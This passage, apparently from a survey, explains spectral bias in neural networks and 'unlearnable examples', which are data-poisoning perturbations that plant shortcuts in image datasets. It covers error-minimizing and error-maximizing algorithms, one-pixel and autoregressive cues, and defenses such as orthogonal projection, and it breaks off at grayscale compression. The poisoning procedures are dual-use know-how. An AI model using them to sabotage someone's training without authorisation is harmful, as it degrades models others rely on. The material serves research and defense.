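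The kernel is usually large for pairs of similar images. If the network's output is too low for a whole group of similar images, a training step on any one of them also reduces the error on the others, so the error shrinks quickly. If the error is a high-frequency function of the input, alternating between too low and too high from one image to its neighbour, the steps work against each other and the error shrinks slowly.

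The mathematics makes this exact by splitting the error into independent components, called eigenfunctions. With squared loss, the component with eigenvalue λ<sub>i</sub> shrinks after t steps to

e<sub>i</sub>(t) = (1 − ηλ<sub>i</sub>)<sup>t</sup> e<sub>i</sub>(0),

where η is the step size, with constant factors absorbed into it. A component with a large eigenvalue disappears quickly. Spectral bias then means that slow functions have the larger eigenvalues.

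Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks of large but finite width. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The network learns lower-degree harmonics faster and needs less width to learn them.

This result shows why the function claim does not imply the image claim. The harmonics of degree 1 are weighted sums of the inputs, and these sums can measure patterns as different as smooth shading and a checkerboard. On an evenly covered sphere, no direction is special, so all weighted sums have the same eigenvalue and the network learns them equally fast. A preference for the smooth pattern must come from the images or from an architecture that treats some directions differently.

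The kernel explanation also has limits. *Spectral methods* (2026), a review, describes it as an explanation for certain situations. The strength of the bias depends on the activation function. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the eigenvalues fall as a power of the frequency for ReLU networks but exponentially for smooth activations such as tanh. There are also exceptions to the order in which frequencies are learned. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) showed that two-layer networks without bias terms (the constants normally added to each unit's input) cannot learn certain low-frequency functions at all.

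Xu and colleagues gave an explanation that does not require a very wide network. They studied tanh networks with one input and one hidden layer, and split the loss into a part for each function frequency. For almost every choice of small weights, the low-frequency part has the larger gradient. Their proof covers only this simple case, although they cite later work that extends it to more general networks.

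### Why smooth patterns can come first in photographs

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so smooth patterns are much stronger than fine ones. The power spectrum is the average squared strength of the patterns at each spatial frequency. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues note that the strength of a pattern in natural images is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is its frequency. Its power is therefore roughly proportional to 1/f², so a pattern with eight cycles across the picture has about 1/64 the power of one with a single cycle.

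In a linear model, this difference in power causes a difference in learning speed. Let x<sub>j</sub> be the strength of pattern j in an image. Suppose that over the training set these strengths are uncorrelated and average zero, so that the variance v<sub>j</sub> of each strength equals the pattern's power. The model computes the score Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>, and training minimises half the average squared difference between the score and the label.

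If w<sub>j</sub>\* is the best weight for pattern j, the gradient for that weight is v<sub>j</sub>(w<sub>j</sub> − w<sub>j</sub>\*). One step of gradient descent with rate η gives

w<sub>j</sub> ← w<sub>j</sub> − ηv<sub>j</sub>(w<sub>j</sub> − w<sub>j</sub>\*).

Each step thus multiplies the remaining distance to the target by 1 − ηv<sub>j</sub>. Starting from zero, the weight after t steps is

w<sub>j</sub>(t) = [1 − (1 − ηv<sub>j</sub>)<sup>t</sup>] w<sub>j</sub>\*.

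With a rate of 0.1 and a variance of 1 at f = 1, the numbers are as follows:

| Cycles across the image | Variance | Share of target after 22 steps | Steps to reach 90% of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 22 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 43% | 91 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 13% | about 370 |
| 8 | 1/64 | 3% | about 1,470 |
| 16 | 1/256 | 1% | about 5,890 |

The highest-frequency pattern that fits across a CIFAR-10 image has sixteen cycles. Each doubling of a pattern's frequency makes learning it about four times slower. The rules for these patterns are all weighted sums of pixel values, so the differences in learning speed come from the photographs and not from the complexity of the rules.

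In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2021) proved a similar formula for linear networks with many wide layers. Early in training, the factor 1 − ηv<sub>j</sub> becomes 1 − ηd<sub>j</sub>L, where L is the number of layers and d<sub>j</sub> measures how much the training images vary along direction j. These directions are the images' principal components, ordered from most to least variation. For photographs, they closely resemble Fourier patterns, because the statistics of photographs are roughly the same at every position.

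Hacohen and Weinshall called the effect principal components bias and described it as "inherently different" from spectral bias. Principal components bias depends on the variation in the input images, regardless of their labels, whereas spectral bias depends on the function that maps images to labels.

They also found the effect in nonlinear convolutional networks, mainly early in training. In one experiment, they trained 100 networks on five classes of small mammals and tested them on images reduced to their leading principal components. With only 1 or 10 components, accuracy peaked after a few passes through the data and then fell. With 100 or 1,000 components, it kept rising for longer. In another experiment, they counted how many components a linear classifier needed to recognise each picture of a cat or dog. The fewer components a picture needed, the earlier the convolutional networks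 learned it (the correlation between number of components and earliness was −0.93).

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues came closer to separating the two meanings of frequency in a single experiment. They added label noise that varied as a wave along one image pattern, then changed the pattern while keeping the wave's function frequency at 0.038. The network fitted the noise most readily along patterns of low but nonzero image frequency. This supports the claim about image frequency for CIFAR-10, but they could not identify the cause. They suggested that training examples might be denser along smooth patterns, that fine patterns might be weaker in natural images, or that convolutional networks might have a built-in preference. The weakness of fine patterns also complicates the comparison, because images differ little along them and the same wave therefore completes fewer cycles across the dataset.

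In trained networks, the two kinds of simplicity can change together. Chang and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a version of CLIP with smoother units and fine-tuned the model. Its sensitivity to low image frequencies fell only slightly, from 3.28 to 3.22 on their scale, while its sensitivity to high frequencies fell from 2.06 to 1.33. A larger version of CLIP showed the same overall shift, but less steadily. These models had already learned from photographs, so the result does not show whether the link would exist without the uneven power spectrum.

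### What the linear calculation does not show

The table gives each weight's progress towards its target, not the size of the target. If a smooth pattern is unrelated to the label, its best weight is zero and the model has nothing to learn from it. The comparison assumes that both patterns are useful, but even then their targets can differ greatly. Hacohen and Weinshall found that the best weights are often larger for the less variable directions, so a fine pattern can matter a great deal by the end of training.

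For planted cues, the size of the target can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that the label y is +1 or −1 and that someone adds a pattern of strength 0.5y to every image. The pattern's total strength is then x = 0.5y + n, where n is its natural variation, unrelated to the label and with variance v. Train one linear model on a smooth pattern with v = 1 and another on a fine pattern with v = 1/64, both at a rate of 0.1. The planted part of the pattern makes the following contributions to the correct answer, where 1 would match the label exactly:

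| Training time | Smooth pattern | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 10 steps | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| End of training | 0.20 | 0.94 |

The weights on the two cues grow equally fast at first because the natural variation averages out of the first training step. After that, real shading obscures the smooth cue and makes it harder to use. Its weight still reaches 90% of its target sooner than the fine cue's weight does, but its target is much lower. In a linear model, the power spectrum therefore favours smooth cues when they are stronger than fine ones, as they usually are in photographs, but not when a planted smooth cue and a fine one are equally strong.

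The calculation also treats each pattern separately, but an image contains many more fine patterns than smooth ones. The number of patterns between f and 2f grows about fourfold each time f doubles. This cancels the fall in power per pattern, so the total power in each such range stays roughly constant. A cue spread over many fine patterns can therefore have a large combined effect even though each of its weights changes slowly.

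Squared loss also matters because it lets every weight reach its target eventually, so slow learning is only a delay. With cross-entropy, a smooth cue that separates the classes within a few hundred steps could cause gradient starvation and leave the fine patterns with small weights for the rest of training.

### Whitening, normalisation, convolution and optimisers

The most direct way to remove the difference in speed is whitening, which rescales the images so that every direction has the same variance. In the linear model, every weight then needs the same 22 steps. Hacohen and Weinshall confirmed this in five-layer linear networks, which no longer learned any principal component ahead of the others when trained on whitened pictures of cats and dogs. Whitening had a weaker effect on nonlinear networks. Different networks still tended to learn the same images early, although the order varied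 more between them than it did without whitening, so variance is only part of the explanation.

Image preparation usually subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. Unlike whitening, this scales every pattern in the channel by the same factor, so a pattern with one cycle still has 64 times the variance of one with eight cycles.

Normalisation layers inside the network could have a larger effect. They rescale the outputs of units, so they can amplify a unit that responds to a faint, fine pattern. When Chang and colleagues reduced the scale of these layers in vision transformers from 1.5 to 0.9 times its original value, the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency sensitivity rose from 2.64 to 3.31. This shows that normalisation can change a trained network's relative sensitivity to low and high image frequencies, but it does not show how normalisation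 affects the order of learning. *Towards the Spectral bias Alleviation by Normalizations in Coordinate Networks* (2024) presents normalisation as a way to reduce spectral bias, but its networks take positions as input, which is the special case where function frequency and image frequency coincide.

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so one weight affects many pixels at once. The filter can be low-pass or high-pass, so convolution could in principle strengthen or weaken the effect of the power spectrum. Hacohen and Weinshall found that linear convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 still learned the more variable directions faster. *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset* (2023) found that these networks also used only the strongest frequencies for each of the dataset's main statistical patterns. This bias favours low frequencies in photographs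 only because they are usually the strongest. The same study found that deep nonlinear networks also learn structure that its theory of linear networks does not capture.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each parameter's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size. If every parameter controlled one spatial frequency, this would largely cancel the differences in the table. But in a linear model that works on pixels, each weight belongs to one pixel and contributes to patterns of every frequency. Adam can therefore reduce differences between pixels without reducing those between frequencies.

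The available evidence suggests that changing the optimiser does not remove either bias. Xu and colleagues trained networks with Adam when they measured function frequency along a single direction, and the networks still fitted slowly varying functions first. For image frequency, Şirin and colleagues changed the optimiser, learning rate and other training settings for two network designs. On tasks that depend on fine texture, the networks still relied mainly on a few low-frequency components. Neither study measured how much the optimiser changed the speed of learning at each image frequency.

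### Predictions for a classifier

The two claims agree in many ordinary cases, because the smooth patterns in photographs are strong and a simple rule can often use them. They disagree when an experimenter controls the cue:

| Experiment | Function claim | Image claim |
|---|---|---|
| A smooth and a fine cue, equally strong, each usable by a simple rule | No preference | Smooth cue first |
| A smooth cue that needs a complicated rule and a fine cue that needs a simple one | Fine cue first | Smooth cue first |
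| A faint and a bold cue of the same image frequency | Bold cue first | No preference |
| A fixed fine pattern added to every image of a class | Easy to learn if strong enough | Slow to learn |

The third row follows from the definition of function frequency. A rule that depends on a faint pattern must change its output over a small distance in pixel space, so it is a higher-frequency function.

If the preference for smooth patterns comes from the images' power spectrum, it should weaken when the images are whitened, and it should weaken or reverse when an experimenter strengthens the fine patterns. A network that kept the same preference under both changes would point to a cause in its architecture.

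Both claims are about the order in which a network learns, whereas a shortcut depends on what the finished network uses. Testing the claims properly requires measurements during training. If a finished network fails when low frequencies are removed from its input images, it may have learned those frequencies first, or they may have carried the most reliable cue.

The distinction also matters for removing a cue, because the effect of blurring or compressing an image depends on the cue's image frequency. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) drew on the frequency principle in their work on planted cues, but spectral bias alone is not enough to predict whether such a cue will be smooth or fine, only that a simple rule will be enough to detect it.

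## How unlearnable examples plant a shortcut

Researchers developed unlearnable examples mainly to protect photographs from being used without permission to train classifiers. The owner perturbs the images before putting them online, so that a classifier someone else trains on them should fail on ordinary photographs. The owner does not know which network that person will choose or how they will train it. The altered images must also look normal, so the usual limit is a change of 8 levels out of 255 in each colour channel of each pixel.

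### The two-level objective

Let δ<sub>i</sub> be the perturbation that the owner adds to training image x<sub>i</sub>. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, stated the owner's aim as

max<sub>δ</sub> E[L(f<sub>θ(δ)</sub>(x), y)], where θ(δ) = arg min<sub>θ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>).

The second part is the collector's training run on the altered images, which produces the parameters θ(δ). The owner wants to maximize the first part, the trained network's average loss on clean images from the same source.

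Solving this problem directly is impractical when the model is a neural network. Its final parameters come from thousands of gradient steps, and every step depends on the perturbations. To decide which way to change a pixel, the owner would have to trace the effect through the whole training run, and do so again after each small adjustment. Researchers therefore solve an easier problem with a surrogate model, a network they use to compute the perturbations before anyone trains on the altered images. Of the two best-known versions, one lowers the surrogate's loss and the other raises it.

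### Perturbations that lower the loss

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, chose perturbations that make the training images easier to classify:

min<sub>θ</sub> min<sub>δ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>).

The loss on clean images has disappeared from the objective. The parameters and the perturbations now both lower the loss on the altered training images. The surrogate is a ResNet-18 that starts with random weights, and for CIFAR-10 the algorithm works as follows:

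1. Train the surrogate for 10 steps of gradient descent on the altered images.
2. Hold its parameters fixed and calculate how the loss for each image would change with each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by 0.8 levels in the direction that lowers the loss, and cut back any total change that exceeds 8 levels. Do this 20 times, recalculating the directions each time.
4. Stop if the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the altered images. Otherwise, return to step 1.

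Steps 1 and 3 reinforce each other. The surrogate picks up a weak association between some pattern and a label, step 3 strengthens that pattern in the images with that label, and the next round of training strengthens the association. Huang and colleagues kept the rounds of training short because a surrogate with enough time to learn the objects would already have a low loss, leaving the perturbations little to reduce.

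This sample-wise version computes a separate perturbation for each image. In the class-wise version, all images of a class share one perturbation. The algorithm builds the shared perturbation from 20% of the training images, one step per image, and stops at an error rate of 10%. A new ResNet-18 reached 94.77% accuracy on clean test images after ordinary training, 19.93% after training on the sample-wise version and 16.42% after training on the class-wise one. The perturbations also worked on networks other than the surrogate, such as DenseNet-121, which reached 20.25% and 14.71%, respectively.

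Huang and colleagues explained the sample-wise result by arguing that a network has nothing to learn from an image that already has almost no loss. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a new network with random weights starts with a high loss on the altered images. It has to learn something to reduce that loss, and the perturbation is the easiest thing to learn.

Wu and colleagues tested this by moving each perturbation to a different image. A network trained on error-minimizing examples predicted the perturbation's label 48.97% of the time, compared with 9.97% for a network trained on clean images. The perturbation alone was enough to determine about half of the first network's answers. For the rest, the network may have needed the perturbation together with its original image.

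### Perturbations that raise the loss

Fowl and colleagues started with a surrogate that they had already trained on clean images, and kept its parameters θ\* fixed. They then chose the perturbations that raised its loss the most:

max<sub>δ</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> L(f<sub>θ\*</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>).

The results are ordinary adversarial examples, which people normally use to fool a trained network. Here they serve as training images and keep their original labels. In a class-targeted variant, the owner assigns each class a different wrong class as its target and perturbs all of its images towards that target. For example, every dog image might receive a perturbation that makes the surrogate classify it as a cat.

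A new ResNet-18 trained on the untargeted examples classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly, but only 6.25% of clean test images, which is worse than guessing. It did about as badly on the clean originals of its own training images (6.16%), so unfamiliar objects did not cause the failure.

Two further experiments revealed the cause. With the class-targeted examples, the new network made the surrogate's mistakes in reverse. If the owner had perturbed dogs so that the surrogate classified them as cats, the new network classified clean cats as dogs. When the researchers replaced the original labels with the surrogate's wrong classifications, so that a perturbed dog was labelled "cat", accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. The perturbations therefore contained patterns, invisible to people, that also occur in clean images of the other class. As a control,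 the researchers trained a network on pictures of house numbers labelled by the same surrogate. It did not reach comparable accuracy, so the surrogate's labels alone could not explain the improvement.

Huang and colleagues had earlier found that sample-wise error-maximizing perturbations did not prevent learning. They used 20 steps per image, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) attributes the different outcomes to the number of steps. That is plausible, but Fowl and colleagues also applied random image transformations while computing the perturbations, so the number of steps was not the only difference.

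### Why opposite objectives both work

One method lowers the surrogate's error and the other raises it, but both have the same effect on the collector's network because both add a pattern that predicts the training label. The error-minimizing method adds a pattern that the surrogate associates with the correct class. The error-maximizing method adds one that the surrogate associates with a different class. If most dogs in the training set carry a "cat" pattern, the collector's network learns that pattern as a cue for "dog", because it starts from random weights and has no earlier association between the pattern and cats.

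At test time, an error-minimizing cue is mostly missing from clean images, so the network has to rely on whatever else it has learned and does slightly better than guessing. An error-maximizing cue is still present, but in images of a different class from the one the network learned to associate with it, which can push accuracy below guessing. These cases correspond to the missing and reversed cues in the two-weight example.

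If this explanation is right, error-maximizing perturbations should also work best when they push all images of a class in the same direction. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, untargeted perturbations moved images into relatively few classes. Many original classes must therefore have shared the same patterns, which made the patterns less useful for telling those classes apart. These perturbations lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 66.56% to 36.63%, while class-targeted perturbations of the same size lowered it to 1.45%.

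### Why a change of 8 levels is enough

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, 8 levels correspond to 8/255, or about 0.031. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If all of them change by the full amount, the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

Suppose every image of a class has the same perturbation, and a unit in the network sums the pixels with weights proportional to that perturbation. If the weight vector has length 1, the perturbation adds 1.74 to the sum for every image of the class. Random changes of the same size would typically change the sum by only 0.031, because the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The aligned perturbation has about 55 times the effect, although each pixel changes by the same amount. Fowl and colleagues found that independent random noise within the same limit reduced ResNet-18's accuracy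 only from 94.56% to 90.52%.

How easily the network can detect this contribution depends on how much the same weighted sum varies among clean images. If every pixel value varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the sum would also have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the planted cue would be about seven times as large. But neighbouring pixels in photographs vary together, so the result depends on the pattern:

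| Pattern with a length of 1.74 | Assumed natural variation (standard deviation) | Cue size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightening | 5.5, if average brightness varies by 0.1 between images | 0.3 |
| Pattern in independent pixels | 0.25 | 7 |
| Fine pattern with little natural variation | 0.05 | 35 |

The standard deviations are only illustrative, but they show why a small change can be a strong cue when it avoids the directions in which photographs vary most. A network layer routinely computes weighted sums, so it can combine 3,072 small changes in a way that a person looking at one image cannot.

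The calculation applies most directly to class-wise perturbations. Sample-wise perturbations differ between images, so they work as a common cue only if they share some regularity within each class.

### Linear separability and synthetic perturbations

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for such a regularity by training a linear classifier on the perturbations alone, each with the label of its image. The perturbations are linearly separable if the classifier can sort them into classes by a weighted sum of pixel values.

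The classifier fitted 100% of both the error-minimizing and the class-targeted error-maximizing perturbations, and 91.5% of the untargeted error-maximizing ones. It also fitted 100% of the perturbations from DeepConfuse and Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks (NTGA), two methods that approximate the original two-level objective more closely. DeepConfuse trains a second network to generate the perturbations, and NTGA uses the neural tangent kernel to estimate the effect of training. The perturbations were far easier to classify than clean CIFAR-10 images, of which the same kind of classifier fitted only 49.9%.

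None of these objectives requires the perturbations to be linearly separable. Yu and colleagues suspected that the surrogates' ReLUs might cause the separability, because a ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space. They recomputed the error-minimizing and error-maximizing perturbations with smooth tanh units instead, and a linear classifier still fitted between 92.7% and 100% of them.

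To test whether separability could cause the failure, they generated separable perturbations without a surrogate or any optimisation. They assigned each class to a different corner of a high-dimensional cube and drew a random point near that corner for each image in the class. For CIFAR-10, each point had 25 numbers, which they arranged in a 5-by-5 grid. They expanded each number into an 8-by-8 block of pixels, cropped the result to the size of the image and scaled it down to a length of at most about 1.30 by the measure used above.

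ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images fell to 13.54%. Generating the perturbations took less than three seconds on one processor core, compared with about an hour on a graphics processor for either surrogate method. These results are strong evidence that a planted cue does not have to depend on anything specific to a network or the images.

Yu and colleagues concluded that linear separability is sufficient for the effect, but one of their experiments contradicts this. When they generated a separate number for each pixel instead of each block, the perturbations were still separable by design, yet test accuracy stayed high. The training procedure randomly cropped and flipped the images, as most do. A shift of a few pixels leaves most of an 8-by-8 block in place but misaligns a pattern that changes from one pixel to the next. A cue must therefore also survive the transformations the collector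 applies during training.

Low-frequency cues do not seem to be the only ones that work, although the successful blocks were smoother than the unsuccessful pixel-by-pixel noise. Huang and colleagues added the same random noise pattern to every image of a class and trained with random shifts and flips. Such noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies on average, but it consists mostly of fine patterns because an image contains many more fine patterns than smooth ones. It still prevented the network from generalising to clean images, at least by the end of training. In Yu and colleagues' unsuccessful version, the perturbations varied within each class, which may have made them harder to recognise after a shift.

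When trained with random class-wise noise, the network first learned to classify clean images, but its accuracy on them later collapsed. Stopping at about the 15th pass through the data would have preserved much of that accuracy. This order fits the claim that networks learn fine patterns slowly, and it shows that a cue learned late can displace what the network has already learned. Class-wise error-minimizing perturbations worked throughout training. Neither experiment varied the frequency of the cue while keeping everything else fixed, so frequency is only one possible reason for the delay. Huang and colleagues started from the opposite view, that networks tend to capture the high-frequency parts of their data.

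### A cue in a single pixel

The one-pixel shortcut of Wu and colleagues needs no surrogate either. For each class, an algorithm tries eight extreme colours, with each channel fully on or fully off, at all 1,024 pixel positions, which gives 8,192 candidates. For each candidate, it measures how far the new colour is from the original in each of the class's images, then divides the mean of these differences by their variance. It selects the candidate with the highest ratio, which favours a change that is large and consistent.

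The limit of 8 levels does not apply to the chosen pixel. Turning a black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, which gives a length of √3 ≈ 1.73. This is almost the same as the maximum length of a perturbation that spreads 8 levels over the whole image. Most one-pixel changes are shorter, but the two kinds of cue can have similar overall strength despite looking very different.

Networks of different designs relied on the pixel. Accuracy on clean images was 11.45% for DenseNet-121, 18.21% for a small vision transformer and 22.19% for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network. When Wu and colleagues moved the altered pixels to images of other classes, ResNet-18 followed the pixel in 72.43% of cases, more often than it had followed the error-minimizing perturbations.

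The Fourier transform of a single changed pixel is equally strong at every spatial frequency, so the pixel's success as a shortcut is hard to explain by a preference for low frequencies. But the pixel is simple in the other sense, because a network can detect it by checking the colour at one position.

### The autoregressive counterexample

Perturbations can succeed without being linearly separable, although by 2022 it seemed that all successful ones were. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) repeated the linear test on more methods and found that autoregressive perturbations were an exception. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of them, compared with 53.88% of clean CIFAR-10 images and at least 99.93% of the perturbations from every other method. Yet ResNet-18 trained on images with autoregressive perturbations reached only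 13.77% accuracy on clean test images.

In an autoregressive pattern, each value is a weighted sum of neighbouring values that come before it. Every class has its own weights, and every image starts from different random values. Images of the same class therefore have different perturbations that follow the same local rule.

A row of four pixels can show why a linear classifier struggles with this. Suppose that in class A each change is the opposite of the one before it, and in class B each change equals the one before it. With starting values of 4 or −4, there are four possible rows:

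| Class | Changes in pixel value | Sum of each pair of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | −4, 4, −4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8, 8, 8 |
| B | −4, −4, −4, −4 | −8, −8, −8 |

No weighted sum of the four pixels can separate the classes. Within each class, one row is the negative of the other, so their weighted sums cancel and the average score is the same for both classes. But a small filter that adds neighbouring pixels gives zero everywhere in class A and a large positive or negative value everywhere in class B. Two ReLUs can then detect a large value of either sign.

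A convolutional layer can apply this kind of filter. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that a two-layer convolutional network can separate autoregressive perturbations. The perturbations are thus simple for the networks that train on them but not for a linear classifier, because how available a cue is depends on the architecture as well as on the cue.

This refutes the claim that a successful perturbation must be linearly separable, but does not explain why optimisation so often produces separable ones. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that separable perturbations are easy to find by optimisation, and note that autoregressive perturbations come from a fixed rule instead. They propose simplicity as a better criterion than separability, but this is hard to test on a new method without a definition of simplicity that covers local rules.

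### Removing a cue by projection

If a cue lies in a few known directions in pixel space, it should be possible to delete those directions and keep the rest of the image. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues turned this idea into a method called orthogonal projection:

1. Train a linear classifier on the altered images. For CIFAR-10, this gives a matrix W with ten columns, one for each class, and 3,072 weights in each column.
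2. Compute a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same directions as the columns of W.
3. Replace each image x with x − QQ<sup>T</sup>x, which removes everything in the image that lies along those directions.
4. Train an ordinary network on the resulting images.

The method does not require the clean originals or the perturbations. It removes at most 10 of the 3,072 dimensions, so most of the image remains. On clean CIFAR-10, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about four percentage points. The researchers compared it on perturbations from 11 methods, including these:

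| Training images | Linear fit to the perturbations | Test accuracy without projection | Test accuracy with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none added | 94.37% | 90.16% |
| Random noise, class-wise | 100% | 10.03% | 90.37% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 100% | 14.49% | 89.98% |
| One pixel, class-wise | 99.93% | 15.35% | 87.94% |
| Synthetic separable | 100% | 25.75% | 87.99% |
| NTGA | 100% | 40.78% | 82.21% |
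| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 100% | 24.56% | 65.17% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 100% | 7.96% | 14.74% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 13.77% | 13.03% |

For class-wise perturbations, the result shows almost directly that the network fails because of the planted cue. Ten perturbations span at most ten directions, and removing approximately those directions restored nearly all of the accuracy. The altered images therefore still contained enough information about the objects, but the network had relied on the cue instead. The result also means that class-wise perturbations offer little protection to the owner of the images. Averaging the images of a class is often enough to reveal the shared pattern.

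Results for sample-wise perturbations vary more. Projection worked well against the synthetic and NTGA perturbations, only partly against the error-minimizing ones, and hardly at all against the error-maximizing ones, although all four types are linearly separable. The first linear test used the perturbations alone, which a collector does not have. In orthogonal projection, the linear classifier has to find the cue in the altered images, where the photographs hide part of it. Even if it does, a perturbation that varies from image to image can contain other cues outside the ten directions that the method deletes. The error-maximizing perturbations, for instance, include patterns that a deep network associates with other classes, and a linear classifier may capture only some of them.

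Adversarial training changes the training images at every step to raise the network's loss, which makes the network less sensitive to small changes. In the same experiments, it gave accuracies of about 84% to 87% on every altered set in the table except the one-pixel set, where accuracy was 11.77%, probably because the procedure covered changes of up to 8 levels and the altered pixel usually changes by much more. Other countermeasures, including grayscale conversion and JPEG compression, alter the images before training without first detecting the cue.

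### Perturbations from a linear classifier

If most successful perturbations are linearly separable, a deep surrogate may be unnecessary. Liu, Chen and Zhang tested this with perturbation-induced linearization (PIL), which computes the perturbations from a linear classifier alone. They first train the classifier g on clean images. Then, with its weights fixed, they choose each perturbation δ to minimise

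0.9 × L(g(δ), y) + 0.1 × KL(g(x − δ), uniform),

where KL is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and "uniform" means an equal probability for every class. The first term makes the perturbation by itself a clear cue for the label. The second makes the altered image uninformative to the linear classifier. Finally, they subtract the perturbation from the image, so the cue that the collector's network learns is its negative.

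Because the classifier is linear, its scores for the altered image equal its scores for the original minus its scores for the perturbation. Subtracting a perturbation that strongly indicates "dog" can therefore cancel the evidence for "dog" that the classifier found in the photograph. The negative of the perturbation also supplies a new cue for the same label.

On CIFAR-10, PIL reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%, and that of four other networks to between 14.05% and 20.32%. Computing the perturbations took 41 seconds, compared with about 1,650 seconds for the error-minimizing method and 40,140 seconds for the class-targeted error-maximizing one. When the researchers added randomly chosen perturbations to clean test images, the network gave the label associated with the perturbation 96.36% of the time. This shows that the network relied much more on the planted cue than Wu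 and colleagues found for error-minimizing perturbations. The PIL perturbations were computed with a surrogate that has no hidden layers or convolutions.

Liu, Chen and Zhang also propose a general explanation, that unlearnable examples make a deep network behave more like a linear model, which limits its ability to learn complex features. They measured linearity with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. A single such step should work particularly well on a nearly linear network. They altered half of the training images with each of eight methods and compared the resulting networks with ones trained on clean images. When the attack moved each pixel value by one level, accuracy fell by 9.6 to 25.4 percentage points more in the networks trained on altered images than in those trained on clean ones. The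 difference for autoregressive perturbations was 25.15 points.

The effect is consistent, but linearity is not the only possible cause. Any network that relies on a cue of at most 8 levels must be sensitive to small changes in its input, whether or not it is close to linear overall. The autoregressive result makes this alternative more plausible, because a network that recognises those perturbations must use a rule that a linear classifier cannot learn. Measuring how the network's output changes along straight lines between images would be a better test of the linearity hypothesis.

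The growing number of methods has led researchers to classify them by how they produce the perturbation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey from May 2026, distinguish three groups:

- Error-based methods use a surrogate's loss. The survey places the methods of Huang and colleagues and of Fowl and colleagues here, along with NTGA and PIL.
- Distribution-based methods construct a pattern without gradients from a surrogate. They include the synthetic, one-pixel and autoregressive perturbations.
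- Representation-based methods change the features that a network extracts from an image, either moving them away from those of the original or towards those of a chosen target.

The survey uses the word "shortcut" only for the second group, which describes how a perturbation is made rather than what a network learns from it. A network trained on error-minimizing or PIL images has also learned a shortcut by the definition of Geirhos and colleagues.

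### When some images lack the cue

In most of the experiments so far, every training image contained a planted cue. The cue's effect largely disappears when a substantial share of the images in each class is left clean. Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10 with sample-wise perturbations and left 20% clean. ResNet-18 reached 86.85% accuracy when trained on the full mix, slightly more than the 84.30% it reached on the clean 20% alone.

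The gradient explains why. The planted cue can fit the altered images, but it is missing from the others, so their loss remains high until the network learns something about the objects. Liu, Chen and Zhang describe this in a simple formula. If a fraction α of the training images is altered, and the average gradients from the altered and clean images are perpendicular, one small step of gradient descent changes the loss on the clean images by approximately

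−η(1 − α)‖∇L<sub>c</sub>‖²,

where η is the step size and ∇L<sub>c</sub> is the average gradient from the clean images. Learning from the clean images becomes slower as α rises, but the altered images do not reverse it. The formula depends on the gradients being perpendicular, which the researchers checked in experiments but did not prove.

The altered images also contribute little to accuracy. With PIL, adding 45,000 altered images to a clean training set improved accuracy less than adding 5,000 clean ones did. An owner who protects some of the images in a class can therefore limit how useful those images are, but cannot stop the collector's network from learning the class from other people's photographs.

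The outcome changes if every image of one class contains the cue and the other classes are clean. Yu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with error-minimizing perturbations, which reduced accuracy on the altered class to 2.4%, while accuracy on the other nine classes was 94.6%. The training set had no clean images of the altered class, so the network could fit that label with the planted cue alone.

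## How compression removes planted shortcuts

Adding clean photographs weakens a planted cue, but a collector may not have any. Compressing the training images requires neither clean photographs nor knowledge of the perturbation. Compression discards some of the information in every image, and if the cue is in the discarded part, the network has to learn from what remains.

### The grayscale result

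In *Going Grayscale*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) magnified the sample-wise error-minimizing perturbations of Huang and colleagues until they were visible. The perturbations varied little across each image but differed strongly between the red, green and blue channels. If the network relied on these colour differences, converting the training images to grayscale should restore its accuracy.

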